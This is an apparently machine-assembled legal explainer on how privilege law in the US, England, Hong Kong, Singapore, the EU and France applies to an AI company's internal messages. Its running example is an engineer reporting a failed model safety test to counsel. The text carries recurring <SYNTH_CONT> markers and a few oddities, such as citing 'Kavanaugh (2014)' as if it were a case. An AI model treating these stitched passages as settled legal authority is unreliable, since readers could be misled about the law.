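A decent argument for requiring direction is that it helps to show that the company is seeking the advice. An employee might write to the legal department to get advice for herself, to complain about her manager, or to put an objection on record. These motives are unlikely if the chairman has asked her to answer counsel's questions. Without the requirement, a court would have to work out her purpose from the message and the surrounding facts.

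The Court's reasoning nevertheless points against requiring a superior's direction. The Court rejected the control-group test because it cut lawyers off from the employees who know the facts. If a junior employee is the only person who knows that something has gone wrong, no superior can direct her to report it. A strict requirement would protect communications made after management had learned of the problem and started an investigation, but not the message that first revealed it. Lawyers seem to need candour just as much at that earlier stage. Direction therefore seems better understood as good evidence that the company wanted legal advice than as a requirement for the privilege.

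A company can also give its direction in advance. In a policy statement issued to employees worldwide, Upjohn told them to refer questions about the policy to the general counsel. The Court relied on the statement only to show that employees understood the legal significance of the investigation. Still, an AI company that instructs its evaluators to tell counsel promptly about any result that may raise a legal question could argue that the engineer was following an instruction from her superiors. The argument would be weaker if the company described this reporting as an ordinary part of its release process, since she might then appear to have written for a business reason.

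The wording of her message also matters. "The model failed the test, please advise whether we can still release it under our published framework" is an explicit request for legal advice. If she only reports the failure and copies in the product team and two executives, the company has to prove later that she wrote to get legal advice.

### Federal rules and state rules

*Upjohn* does not apply in every American court. In that case the Supreme Court interpreted Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, under which federal judges develop privilege from common-law principles "in the light of reason and experience". A state court applying its own privilege law can reach a different answer, and some states have kept the control-group test.

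California law also departs somewhat from *Upjohn*. In *Snider v. Superior Court* (2003), a California appeal court declined to follow *Upjohn* on state-law grounds, according to a note on Westlaw's copy of the *Upjohn* opinion. This matters to AI companies because several of the largest, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are headquartered in California.

Different privilege rules could therefore apply to the same message in different disputes. Federal privilege law applies if a federal grand jury investigates the company, while a state judge will look to state law if an injured user sues in state court. When the engineer writes to counsel, she can't know which of these, if either, will happen. In a state that uses the control-group test, her message would probably not be privileged unless she had a substantial part in deciding what the company did about the advice. An evaluator whose approval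 the company needs before a release might be able to argue that she had such a part, but one who only reports scores could not.

### Messages with a legal and a business purpose

Even when an employee counts as the client, privilege covers only communications made for the purpose of legal advice. A message about a failed test often has other purposes too, since the company may want to know whether it can lawfully release the model, whether customers will be angry and how long a repair would take. Federal appeals courts agree that the legal purpose must be important, but they describe how important in different ways.

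The Ninth Circuit's *In re Grand Jury* (2022) matters most to companies in California, because the court reviews the federal trial courts there. A grand jury investigating a company's owner demanded documents from the company and its law firm. Both withheld communications that mixed legal advice with tax help, and the trial judge held them in contempt. They asked the appeals court to borrow a test from work product doctrine, under which a document would be privileged if someone wrote it because of a legal need and would not otherwise have written it in much the same form.

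The Ninth Circuit held that the primary purpose of a communication must be to give or receive legal advice, and refused to apply the looser test used for work product. Work product protects a lawyer's preparation for litigation, so it makes sense to protect whatever the lawyer produced because of that litigation. Privilege is meant to encourage candour about any legal matter. The judges feared that a looser test for privilege would give companies a reason "to add layers of lawyers to every business decision".

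Kavanaugh (2014), in *In re Kellogg Brown & Root, Inc* (KBR), had taken a more generous view of the same test. A whistle-blower suing KBR under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud on the government, wanted the results of the company's internal investigation. The trial judge ordered KBR to hand them over because Defense Department rules required the company to investigate such allegations, whether or not it wanted legal advice. He held that the privilege applied only if the communications would not have been made "but for" the need for that advice.

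Kavanaugh called this a "false dichotomy". A company can investigate both to comply with a regulation and to learn its legal position, and identifying a single main purpose may be impossible. He held that legal advice only had to be "one of the significant purposes" of the investigation, so the results were privileged even if a regulation had required KBR to investigate.

The difference between the two courts matters when the purposes are equally important. Under Kavanaugh's version, a company that investigates a dangerous model failure equally for safety and for legal advice can claim privilege. Under a test based on the one primary purpose, its claim may fail, much as the British Railways Board's did when its accident report served safety and litigation equally. The Ninth Circuit saw merit in Kavanaugh's reasoning but left open whether to adopt it. It thought the choice would matter only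 in "truly close cases", and that his reasoning suited corporate investigations better than tax work.

Truly close cases may be more common at an AI company than in a tax practice. Whether a model is safe to release and whether the company may lawfully release it are often nearly the same question, especially if it has publicly promised certain testing. Routine evaluations would still not be privileged under either version.

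The Supreme Court agreed to hear *In re Grand Jury* but dismissed the case in 2023 without deciding it (Reed Smith, *In re Grand Jury*). According to an account of the hearing on JD Supra, which publishes lawyers' commentary, the justices seemed worried that companies would abuse the "significant purpose" version of the test. Lower courts still use both versions.

The newest of these rulings is the Sixth Circuit's *In re FirstEnergy Corp* (2025). FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, had allegedly paid millions of dollars to the campaign funds of Larry Householder, a state politician, in return for a law that would give it a $1.3 billion bailout. When prosecutors charged Householder in July 2020 and sent subpoenas to FirstEnergy, its share price fell 45% in a day. Within a week, the company and a committee of its board had each hired a law firm to investigate. Shareholders who were suing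 FirstEnergy then demanded everything the two investigations had produced.

The trial judge gave it to them because FirstEnergy had used the findings to make business decisions, including about its staff, and he inferred that it had wanted business advice all along. The appeals court overruled him before the lawsuit had ended, which is unusual. It held that what matters is whether a company seeks legal advice, "not what it later does with that advice". Almost any company facing criminal charges and many lawsuits will also have business reasons for wanting to know what happened.

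The shareholders also argued that the lawyers had only passed on facts. The court accepted that a lawyer can't hide a fact by telling it to a client, but said there is "no such thing as legal advice without facts". The two firms had worked out what happened, whether it was lawful and what liability might follow, and this was legal advice.

The decision helps AI companies because it means counsel's advice does not lose privilege when managers use it to postpone a release. But the facts were unusually favourable to privilege. The shareholders themselves had conceded that FirstEnergy would not have investigated without the federal case, and litigation was so clearly coming that the materials also qualified as work product. Privilege would be much harder to defend for a review that a safety team starts on its own and counsel joins later.

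### Contractors and outside evaluators

AI companies also rely on people they do not employ, such as contractors who write tests and specialist firms that try to make a model behave dangerously. English law denies legal advice privilege to what contractors, like most employees, tell the company's lawyers. American courts have extended the privilege to some contractors.

Some federal courts treat a contractor as an employee for privilege purposes if she is the functional equivalent of one. A contractor who has worked inside an AI company's evaluation team for a year, answers to its manager and knows things that no employee knows would have a fair claim to qualify. Courts would then assess her exchanges with counsel as they would an employee's. An outside firm that tests many companies' models and delivers a report at the end would find it harder to qualify.

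The other route is the Kovel rule, named after a 1961 case about an accountant who worked for a law firm. It covers a skilled person who acts as the lawyer's agent and helps the lawyer advise the client. For example, counsel might hire a machine-learning specialist to explain why a model gave a user dangerous instructions, so that counsel can assess the company's liability. In the KBR case, Kavanaugh wrote that communications with non-lawyers acting as lawyers' agents in internal investigations are "routinely protected" (quoted in JD Supra).

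If litigation is expected, the company may not need either rule. Rule 26(b)(3) expressly extends work product protection to material prepared by a party's "consultant" or "agent".

Sharing information with an outside evaluator creates a separate risk. A company that voluntarily tells a third party what its lawyers advised generally waives the privilege in that advice, but it loses work product protection only by disclosing the material to an adversary. In the Sixth Circuit case, the judges rejected the shareholders' argument that FirstEnergy had waived both protections by giving thousands of documents to its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers. The auditor's records suggested that FirstEnergy had withheld the privileged documents, and an auditor with a professional duty of confidentiality was not an adversary. Disclosure to an evaluator that had promised to publish its findings, or to report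 them to a regulator, would be riskier.

### Notes made with a chatbot

In February 2026, two federal trial courts considered people's use of chatbots to prepare for their own cases. They reached opposite results, but disagreed less than those results suggest.

The ruling less favourable to users is *United States v. Heppner* (Rakoff, 2026). Prosecutors accused Bradley Heppner, an executive, of defrauding investors of more than $150 million. When FBI agents searched his home, they seized about 31 documents recording his exchanges with Claude, Anthropic's AI model. He had used it to outline possible defences after learning that he was the target of the investigation. His lawyers had not asked him to do this, but he later shared the results with them.

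Judge Rakoff held that none of it was privileged. In his view, it was enough that Claude is not a lawyer. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to collect what users typed, train its models on it and disclose it to third parties, including regulators. He found the purpose of the exchanges a closer question. Because Heppner had acted on his own initiative, Rakoff asked whether he had wanted legal advice from Claude itself, and noted that Claude tells users it cannot give any. The documents did not become privileged when Heppner later sent them to his lawyers. If he had typed in anything his lawyers had told him, he had waived the privilege in that information.

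Rakoff also refused to treat the documents as work product, because Heppner's lawyers had neither prepared them nor asked for them, and they did not reveal the lawyers' strategy at the time. He acknowledged that another judge in the same district had read the protection more widely, but he disagreed with her. Morgan Lewis' *When AI Meets Privilege* (2026) points out that his ruling also departs from other recent civil cases, which follow the wording of Rule 26(b)(3). That rule covers material prepared by a "party or its representative", not just by lawyers.

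In *Warner v. Gilbarco, Inc.* (2026), a civil case in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, Sohyon Warner was suing Gilbarco without a lawyer, and the company wanted every document about her use of AI tools in the lawsuit. Magistrate Judge Patti refused, first because Gilbarco had asked too late. He added that the material was protected as work product, and that a person representing herself can claim that protection. Using ChatGPT had not waived it, he said, because AI programs are "tools, not persons" and a waiver requires disclosure to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one.

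The two judges disagree about whether a party's own preparation counts as work product. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) notes that Patti did not address attorney-client privilege, so it is not clear that the judges disagree about that too. Patti's order also shows that a company's lawyers are in a much better position. He let Gilbarco withhold two reports by its in-house compliance investigators as both privileged and work product, after reading them and concluding that the company had expected litigation.

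Neither case involved an employee using her company's own system. Heppner had used the consumer version of Claude, according to O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026), and Rakoff did not consider a private tool that a legal department had set up. A commentator in the National Law Review argues that the most important case, one where a client has a lawyer and uses a business AI product, is still to come.

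Suppose the evaluation engineer asks her company's internal model to help her write to counsel about the failed test. *Upjohn* should apply to her finished message as it would to any other, since neither ruling suggests that using software to draft a message to a lawyer makes it less privileged. It is less certain that her prompts and the model's replies are privileged.

Rakoff's point about confidentiality would have much less force if she works at Anthropic and uses Claude on an internal system, because the record would be held by her own employer rather than a third party. Rakoff also distinguished Heppner's documents from confidential notes that a client makes to show a lawyer, and her draft looks much like such notes. (Picken protected the client group's own notes in *Aabar* on similar reasoning, though the employee would be outside that group in England.) The argument for confidentiality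 is weaker if colleagues with no need to see her drafts can search the logs, or if the company uses the logs in later training.

If she asks the model whether the release would be illegal, she is seeking legal advice from something that is not a lawyer, no longer just preparing a question for counsel, and Rakoff's other objections apply even on a private system. The company's position would improve if counsel had told her to use the tool. Rakoff said that Claude might then "arguably" have worked like a lawyer's agent under the Kovel rule, but he did not have to decide the point. *Warner* would not help her much, because two days before a launch there may be no litigation in prospect, and without it there is no work-product protection.

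## What happens when an AI company works in several countries?

The same message from an engineer to her company's lawyers can be privileged in one court but have to be disclosed to an opponent in another. English courts apply English privilege law to every document, wherever its author was. American federal courts often apply the law of the country with the strongest interest in keeping the message confidential. When the European Commission investigates a company under competition law, messages to in-house lawyers are not privileged, whoever wrote them.

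Suppose the evaluation engineer works in London for the British subsidiary of a Californian AI company and tells the company's lawyers that the model has failed its test.

### English courts use their own rules

When investors asked RBS for its interview notes, the bank also argued that US law protected the notes even if English law did not. RBS said the court should apply US law because the work was so closely connected with the United States. The Washington office of Wilmer Hale, an American law firm, had been primarily responsible for advising RBS on how to answer the American subpoenas. Hildyard was prepared to assume that the notes would be privileged under *Upjohn*, but he applied English law and RBS lost.

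English judges have applied English law to privilege claims since at least 1859. RBS pointed out that in the earlier cases the foreign rule had been narrower, so applying English law had protected the client. Hildyard thought this was probably true, but he saw no rational basis for using English law only when it helps the party claiming privilege. RBS had proposed using the law of the country most closely connected with the lawyers' engagement. Judges would then have to identify the right foreign law and decide what it says before the trial, perhaps after hearing rival experts. Hildyard also regarded the balance between privilege and disclosure as a matter of English public policy.

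One of the textbooks Hildyard quoted says the courts have never properly explained the rule, and another says there are "strong grounds" for reconsidering it. The rule can also help a company. In a 1968 dispute over the will of Sir Oliver Duncan, an English judge protected letters to foreign lawyers even though the law where those lawyers practised would not have protected the letters.

An English judge can still refuse to let an opponent inspect an unprivileged document. Hildyard accepted that a legitimate expectation of privilege under foreign law might justify refusing inspection in a special case, and he was troubled by the assurances RBS had given its interviewees. But the investigations concerned matters central to the prospectus, which was subject to English law, so a claim in England "cannot have been thought altogether unlikely". An AI company that offers its model to the British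 public would have the same difficulty. If a failed safety test suggests that users may come to harm, the company would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen an English lawsuit.

### American courts look for the country with the strongest interest

Many American federal courts use the "touch base" test. A federal appeals court in New York explained it in 2020 in *Mangouras v. Squire Patton Boggs* (reproduced on FindLaw). The captain of the *Prestige*, an oil tanker that sank off Spain in 2002, wanted documents from Spain's American lawyers to use in proceedings abroad. The lawyers replied that Spanish law protected the documents.

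The court held that the judge must first decide which country's privilege law applies. The judge should apply the law of the country with the "most direct and compelling interest" in whether the communications stay confidential, unless that law offends American public policy. That country will be the one where the client and lawyer formed their relationship, or where the relationship was centred when they communicated. Communications about American legal proceedings or American law "touch base" with the United States, so American law governs them even if the lawyers are foreign.

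In the Volkswagen emissions litigation, a US court applied US privilege law even though the company had hired the law firm Jones Day in Germany and many of the interviews took place there. According to Presnell on Privileges' *Touch Base Court Applies U.S. Privilege Law to German Internal Investigation* (2017), the court did so mainly because Volkswagen had retained the firm to represent it before the American authorities. RBS had argued for US law on very similar facts in the English court and failed.

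Under this test, the result for the London engineer could depend on what she asks. If she asks whether the release would break a Californian statute, an American federal court would probably apply US law, and her message could be privileged under *Upjohn*. If she asks London lawyers about the company's duties under British law, the same court might conclude that the relationship was centred in England. It would then apply the English rule, and her message could lose its protection in the United States as well. The public-policy exception might still protect the message, but a company could not safely rely on it.

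A company can't ensure which country's privilege law will apply by choosing a governing law in its contracts. McGuireWoods (2014) describes a New York case about messages to and from in-house lawyers in Russia and the Netherlands. Under the contracts, British and Canadian law governed any disputes, but the judge applied Russian and Dutch privilege law because those countries had a strong interest in how their own lawyers' communications were treated.

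Privilege can also depend on the lawyer's status. Bloomberg Law's *Protecting Client Communications With Foreign Counsel From Discovery in U.S. Litigation* reports two New York rulings, one concerning the Bank of China, that US privilege does not cover foreign in-house counsel who do not belong to their country's bar. An engineer's message to such a lawyer might therefore meet every condition in *Upjohn* and still not be privileged.

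American practice varies. The 2020 ruling concerned documents wanted for foreign proceedings, and it binds federal courts in New York and two neighbouring states, but not in California. The Restatement, an influential summary of American case law, points to a different approach. Mintz (2016), a law firm, warned that under that approach a lawyer's notes of an interview in Seoul might have to be disclosed, although notes of the same conversation in Manhattan would probably be privileged. State courts also have their own rules.

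### Hong Kong, Singapore and Australia

Other common law courts have moved away from the narrow English client, though by different routes.

Hong Kong's Court of Appeal rejected the *Three Rivers* approach in June 2015, in *CITIC Pacific*, a dispute between a company and the authorities, including the police. The court held that the client is the corporation, and that the question is which employees it has authorised to obtain legal advice on its behalf (Conventus Law, 2015). Under the court's test, a confidential internal document is privileged if the dominant purpose of making it was to help the company get legal advice, according to Ropes & Gray's *Legal Advice Privilege HK Court of Appeal Steers Away from Three Rivers* (2015).

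Mr Justice Tomlinson used essentially the same test in *Three Rivers (No 5)* before the English Court of Appeal reversed him. Liu and Wong (2016), in *The scope of legal advice privilege in Hong Kong*, welcomed the change in Hong Kong, partly because a test of purpose fits the reason the privilege exists. Baker McKenzie's *Recent issues* still treats *CITIC Pacific* as the key Hong Kong case.

Under this test, a memo the engineer writes for her manager so that the company can get legal advice could be privileged in Hong Kong, although it is not in England. Her ordinary test report would not be privileged in either place.

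Singapore reached a similar result while saying it agreed with the English case. The finance manager of a brewing company had borrowed from four foreign banks in the company's name and kept the money. When the banks sued, they asked for draft reports by PricewaterhouseCoopers, the accountants who had investigated the fraud alongside the company's lawyers. The trial judge thought *Three Rivers (No 5)* inconsistent with Singapore's Evidence Act, which protects communications made to a lawyer "by or on behalf of his client".

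In *Skandinaviska Enskilda Banken AB (Publ), Singapore Branch v Asia Pacific Breweries (Singapore)* (2007), the Singapore Court of Appeal found no inconsistency. It gave the English decision the more generous reading, under which an employee needs only the company's authority to communicate with its lawyers to get advice. The court added that this authority can be implied if communicating with the lawyers is related to the employee's work or arises out of it.

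This last point may matter more to technical staff than anything else in the judgment. An engineer whose job is to test models for dangerous behaviour has a good argument that telling counsel about a dangerous result arises out of her work, even if no policy mentions it. The argument fails in England because Hildyard and the Court of Appeal in *ENRC* read *Three Rivers (No 5)* more strictly.

Australian law appears to go further still. The Singapore court noted that following the Australian decision *Pratt Holdings* could extend legal advice privilege to communications from third parties. If an outside firm tested a model so that the company could get legal advice, its report might then be protected even if no lawsuit was expected. *Counter-currents to Three Rivers* lists Australia, Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States among the places that have rejected the narrow definition of the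 client.

### In-house lawyers and the European Commission

In EU competition investigations, privilege depends partly on whether the client employs the lawyer. The EU's Court of Justice held in *AM and S* (1982) that privilege covers communications with an independent lawyer for the purposes of the client's defence, and that a lawyer employed by the client is not independent. In *Akzo Nobel* (2010), the company argued that its in-house lawyer belonged to the Dutch bar and had to follow the bar's professional rules. The court answered that he still depended on his employer economically and could not be as independent as an outside lawyer.

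Privilege does not protect a chief executive's request for advice from her own general counsel against the European Commission, any more than it protects an engineer's message. To be protected, the company must consult an outside lawyer who is entitled to practise in an EU member state, which excludes most of the American firms that advise AI companies. This is hard to arrange when someone finds a problem two days before a release.

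The Commission also enforces the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which other companies build products, and can require them to supply documents and information. *AM and S* and *Akzo* concerned its competition powers and predate the Act, so neither decides whether in-house legal advice is protected in an AI investigation. The court excluded in-house advice from protection because employed lawyers lack independence, and that reason applies equally to advice on a model's safety, though a provider could argue that the exclusion belongs to competition law. It is prudent to assume that the Commission could read messages containing in-house legal advice.

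### France's new confidentiality rule

*Akzo* leaves EU countries free to protect in-house advice under their own law, as a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, noted. France has now passed a law protecting such advice, which matters to AI companies based there, such as Mistral. Parliament adopted the law on 14 January 2026, and it appeared in the official journal on 25 February. It takes effect on a date the government sets by decree, no later than 1 February 2027.

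The French law protects much less than English or American privilege. According to the Sénat's *Proposition de loi relative à la confidentialité des consultations des juristes d'entreprise* (2026), it covers written legal advice by an in-house lawyer or a member of the lawyer's team under the lawyer's control. The author must have a master's degree in law or an equivalent, and the lawyer must have had training in ethics. The document must name its author, carry a prescribed label and have its own place in the company's files. It must be meant only for the company's governing bodies, bodies that advise them, or the governing bodies of a controlling company or a controlled subsidiary.

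That list does not cover an engineer's message to counsel. It also does not seem to cover advice that counsel writes for her, since she is not a governing body. If she reports a failed test and counsel responds by advising the board to postpone the release, the advice can be confidential although her report is not.

This follows from the law's purpose. English and American judges mostly worry that the client will hold back, whereas French legislators worried that the lawyer would. Another Assemblée nationale report raised the question of how companies' internal alert systems could work if their own lawyers censor themselves for fear of the consequences.

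The protection does not apply in criminal or tax proceedings. In administrative cases, a judge can lift it if the advice was meant to facilitate or encourage a punishable breach. France's constitutional court, the Conseil constitutionnel, upheld the law in *Décision n° 2026-900 DC du 18 février 2026* (2026) and extended a similar power to civil and commercial cases where the document was meant to help someone commit fraud. The court also noted that regulators can still obtain other company documents that reveal a breach. The results of a failed evaluation could easily be among them.

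The confidentiality is expressly subject to the EU authorities' powers of inspection, and the wording is not limited to competition cases. So a French company could not use it to withhold a document from the Commission in an AI Act investigation.

### Which company in the group is the client?

AI companies often consist of several legal entities. For example, a parent in California may own a subsidiary in London, and a nonprofit may control the commercial business. Each entity is a separate legal person and can be a separate client, even if the same lawyers advise them all and the staff think of themselves as working for one company.

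In the Singapore brewery case, a committee of the parent company's board appointed the lawyers and accountants, but the banks sued the subsidiary. The trial judge held that the privilege extended to the lawyers' communications with the subsidiary as well as with the parent's committee. Both companies hoped to defeat the banks' claims, and nobody suggested that their interests differed.

When the entities are separate clients, they need a legal basis for sharing advice with each other, because disclosure to an outsider can waive privilege. One basis is common interest, which lets a client share privileged advice with someone who has the same legal interest without losing privilege against everyone else. A parent and subsidiary facing the same claim over the same model would probably qualify. A shared interest in the product's success is commercial and may not be enough.

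Common interest preserves a privilege that already exists. If the London engineer's message was never privileged under English law, forwarding it to the Californian parent does not make it privileged in an English court.

Sharing legal advice within a corporate group is harder when one member is a nonprofit. The nonprofit's directors may have to consider whether a release fits its charitable purpose, while the commercial company's directors want to know whether they can defend the release in court. If the nonprofit might try to block the release, the two have opposing interests on the very issue they need advice about. Sharing the company's advice with the nonprofit then looks more like disclosure to an opponent, and a lawyer acting for both may have to stop.

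The French law deals with groups more directly, by allowing advice to go to the governing bodies of companies linked by control. But it refers to an *entreprise* that controls the lawyer's employer, and a controlling nonprofit might not count as one.

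## Who inside the company may be told counsel's advice?

A company can usually share its lawyers' advice with any employee who needs it for their work, including an engineer outside the client group, without losing privilege, as long as everyone keeps it confidential. *Three Rivers (No 5)* does not prevent this, because the case was about what employees told the lawyers or wrote for them, not about who could read the lawyers' advice.

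### Passing advice on in England

Privilege extends to internal documents that reproduce legal advice "for dissemination to those who need it", so long as circulating them does not destroy confidentiality (Trower, 2020, *A v B & Anor*). The rule is not new, since Casemine's summary of the 2004 judgment in *USP Strategies Plc & Anor v. London General Holdings Ltd & Ors* cites *The Good Luck*, reported in 1992, for the point that privilege covers advice as it circulates inside the client company.

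In *USP Strategies*, the defendants showed a legal opinion to someone outside the company. They were competing with the claimants for a contract with Powerhouse, and they showed it the opinion in confidence to persuade it that their scheme would work. The claimants later wanted to use passages in Powerhouse's documents that referred to the opinion. 5RB's *USP Strategies plc & Anor v London General Holdings Ltd & Ors* reports that Mr Justice Mann held that the defendants kept their privilege, even in a short extract. According to Casemine, the claimants also argued that a summary should not qualify because it might be inaccurate, but the judge thought this distinction illogical. Counsel's advice therefore stays privileged whether a product manager forwards the email or puts it in her own words.

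Mann allowed witnesses to say that they had relied on legal advice, provided they did not reveal what it was. It is less clear whether the topic of the advice is privileged. According to Casemine's account, references to the subject matter are not privileged, but HSF Kramer says that the fact of taking advice on a specific topic may be, citing a 2026 tribunal decision on whether Boris Johnson had sought advice about the lawfulness of the Covid-19 lockdown. An opponent could therefore probably see the statement "we've spoken to legal", but might not be entitled to see "we've asked legal whether the failed test breaches our framework".

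### Documents that only hint at the advice

Most business documents record a decision that somebody made after hearing from counsel, without quoting counsel. An opponent may still be able to guess the advice from the decision.

English judges disagree about how clearly a document must point to counsel's advice to be privileged. HSF Kramer describes two conflicting High Court rulings. In 2007 the court said that a document is not privileged merely because a reader can infer the advice from it, unless perhaps the inference is "obvious and inevitable". In 2017, in a case about the Edwardian Group, another judge declined to follow that ruling and required only a "definite and reasonable foundation" for the inference. If only part of a document reveals advice, the company blacks out that part and discloses the rest.

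Trower was stricter. A company, which the judgment calls A, was trying to stop B from giving six documents to the Financial Reporting Council, the UK's audit regulator. A claimed legal advice privilege in five of them, including two sets of executive committee minutes that its general counsel had been the last person to edit. The file data showed that he had spent two minutes on one set and no time on the other. Trower rejected the claim over the minutes because nothing suggested that the general counsel had done more than act as secretary, as lawyers often do at important meetings. He gave little weight to the heading "privileged and confidential" because organisations often use it without much thought. A also lost on its risk register, which a lawyer had helped to prepare, because the register did not contain the substance of any advice. In a draft of the chairman's speech, Trower protected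 only a solicitor's deleted comment that was still visible.

The risk register is the closest of these to an AI company's release documents. An entry reading "cyber misuse: retest before launch" might reflect counsel's advice, but under Trower's approach the company would have to disclose it.

Privilege is more likely to cover a lawyer's updates to a committee than the minutes a lawyer takes of its meetings. Mills & Reeve's *Privilege and disclosure of internal documents* recounts how a judge in a dispute over interest-rate swaps refused to accept RBS's claim to privilege in several kinds of document that its lawyers had prepared about meetings of a senior committee. WilmerHale's *High Court Reaffirms the Broad Scope of Legal Advice Privilege* discusses a later ruling in the same litigation, from November 2015, in which another judge confirmed that privilege can cover a lawyer's factual updates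 as well as statements of the law, if there is a relevant legal context.

### The American need-to-know test

US courts ask whether the company limited the advice to people who needed to know it. *Federal Trade Commission v. GlaxoSmithKline* (Ginsburg, 2002) depended almost entirely on who had received the documents. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating whether the drug company had misused patent listings to delay cheaper versions of its antidepressant Paxil. By the time the case reached the appeals court, 91 documents were in dispute. The FTC argued that the company had lost its privilege by sending them to too many employees and outside consultants. The trial judge agreed, faulting the company for not explaining why each employee had received a copy.

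The appeals court reversed him. GlaxoSmithKline had produced a log naming every intended recipient and giving the job titles of those who weren't lawyers. One of its vice presidents swore that the recipients all had to contribute to the legal department's work or receive its advice, and were all bound to keep the contents confidential. Ginsburg thought this was enough. He called justifying each name a "Herculean" task, especially once senders and recipients had left the company, and saw no use in judges reviewing such business decisions. The company only had to show it had confined the documents to "specific individuals whose corporate duties relate generally to the contents".

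The court applied the same reasoning to public relations and government affairs consultants who had worked as part of the company's teams. An AI company could rely on that reasoning when it has to share counsel's advice with a contractor who works within its evaluation team.

Ginsburg contrasted the case with an earlier one, *Coastal States*, in which an organisation had sent its memoranda to all its area offices and admitted that it did not know who had seen them. The test is lenient mainly towards companies that keep a list of recipients. If counsel posts advice in a chat channel that any of 2,000 employees can join, the company may struggle to show that it restricted who could see the advice.

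### Emails to lawyers and colleagues together

Advice stays privileged as it circulates, but the discussion around it often isn't privileged to begin with. In *The Civil Aviation Authority v R Jet2.com Ltd* (2020), the Court of Appeal dealt with the common case of an email sent to a lawyer and several colleagues at once.

The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA), which regulates UK airlines, issued a press release criticising Jet2 for refusing to join a scheme for resolving passengers' complaints. Jet2's chairman wrote to object. The CAA replied, then published the correspondence and gave it to the *Daily Mail*. Jet2 challenged the CAA's conduct in court and asked for every draft of the reply and the records of staff discussing them. The CAA refused because one of its in-house lawyers had been involved in preparing the drafts.

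The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) lost the case. *CAA v R (on the application of Jet2.com Limited)* (Rogerson, Withers and Shields, 2020) sets out how a court should find the dominant purpose of an email sent to both lawyers and non-lawyers. If the email is mainly meant to settle what the company will ask its lawyer, it is privileged even though non-lawyers also receive it. If the sender mainly wants commercial views, it generally isn't privileged, even if she would also like the lawyer's opinion. Anything that might disclose the legal advice someone requested or received can still be privileged.

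The same approach applies to records of meetings, so a company may have to separate the exchanges with the lawyer from the commercial discussion. The court was more protective of what lawyers send, saying judges would be "extremely reluctant" to examine whether a lawyer's message to a client had legal advice as its dominant purpose. In a long thread, counsel's answer is therefore more likely to be privileged than the question that prompted it.

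The Court of Appeal's test has to be applied to each document or communication, so an attachment does not automatically take on the status of the email that carries it. For example, a note written to brief counsel can be privileged even if an evaluation report attached to the same email is not. The trial judge had held that when CAA staff sent a draft to lawyers and non-lawyers in the same email, neither the email nor the draft as the non-lawyers received it was privileged. But a draft prepared mainly to get legal advice would stay privileged if a non-lawyer saw it later.

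In 2018, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. again applied Kavanaugh's looser "significant purposes" test, in a ruling that protected a drug manufacturer's documents (available on FindLaw). A question asked equally for legal and commercial reasons could be privileged under that test but not under the English one.

### One channel for a release decision

Suppose an AI company opens a private channel to decide whether to release a model that has failed a safety test. The channel's members are in-house counsel, the head of safety, a product manager and the evaluation engineer. All four need the advice, but only the head of safety belongs to the client group under English law. Nobody yet expects litigation.

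| Message | English court | US federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Counsel advises that a release now would breach the company's published framework | Privileged | Privileged |
| The head of safety asks counsel whether a partial release would be lawful | Privileged, if advice is the dominant purpose | Privileged |
| The product manager asks everyone whether Thursday's launch can go ahead | Not privileged | Depends on how important the legal purpose was |
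| The engineer explains to counsel, who has asked, why the test failed | Not privileged | Probably privileged, though the test result itself is not |
| The product manager tells the launch team what counsel advised | Privileged, if they need it and keep it confidential | Privileged on the same conditions |
| The release log reads "launch moved to Monday" | Not privileged | Not privileged |

In an English lawsuit, the company's lawyers would have to go through this channel message by message. A second channel, used only for legal questions, would make that easier because each message would have a clearer purpose and fewer readers. In the Jet2 judgment, which Rogerson and colleagues quote, the court said that people who want the privilege "should be expected to take proper care when they do so".

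Splitting the discussion can leave mistakes in the legal advice uncorrected, however, because the legal and technical questions depend on each other. Counsel might advise that the company can defend the release because the failed test concerns a feature that will be switched off. The engineer may know that outside developers can switch it back on, but if she sees only the technical channel, she has no reason to correct counsel. The head of safety may not know enough to do so.

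The company can let her read the legal channel, since it may share advice with people who need it. But in England, if she replies "that's wrong, developers can turn it on", her message comes from outside the client group, so an opponent could probably obtain it, except for any words that reveal counsel's advice. That risk is real, but it seems small compared with the benefit of catching the mistake before launch.

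### Directors and board committees

Directors have a stronger claim to see legal advice than most employees, because the board is responsible for the company's decisions. In Delaware, where OpenAI and Anthropic are incorporated, courts treat a director as a joint client for advice the company receives while he is on the board. The Delaware Court of Chancery held in *Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) that a company therefore can't normally use privilege to keep that advice from him. The company may be able to withhold advice if the directors agreed to a different arrangement in advance, if the board openly set up a special committee with its own lawyers, or if the director has fallen out with the company so plainly that he can no longer reasonably think its lawyers are acting for him.

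English directors can generally see the company documents they need to carry out their duties, but a court may refuse a director who wants them for another purpose. Being entitled to read the advice does not make a director part of the client group. The Governor of the Bank of England, for example, ran the Bank but was not part of its client group.

Shareholders have no comparable access. An old English rule generally stopped a company from claiming privilege against its own shareholders. In 2024, in an earlier ruling in the Glencore case, Picken concluded that the rule no longer existed, and the Privy Council agreed in a separate case in 2025.

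A board committee can be part of the company's client group without being a separate client. For example, a safety committee that reviews evaluations and puts questions to the general counsel is still taking advice for the company. The committee looks like a separate client once the board has authorised it to hire its own lawyers for its own task, such as investigating whether executives bypassed a safety review, and those lawyers answer to the committee. It can then keep its lawyers' advice from the executives it is investigating, and needs to be careful about forwarding the advice to the company's general counsel, who may work closely with those executives.

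### What Mira Murati heard about the safety board

Employees often hear a lawyer's advice secondhand, from a colleague. In May 2026, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described one such conversation in recorded testimony shown at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. She said Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the internal safety board that reviewed models before release. Asked whether she believed Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*.

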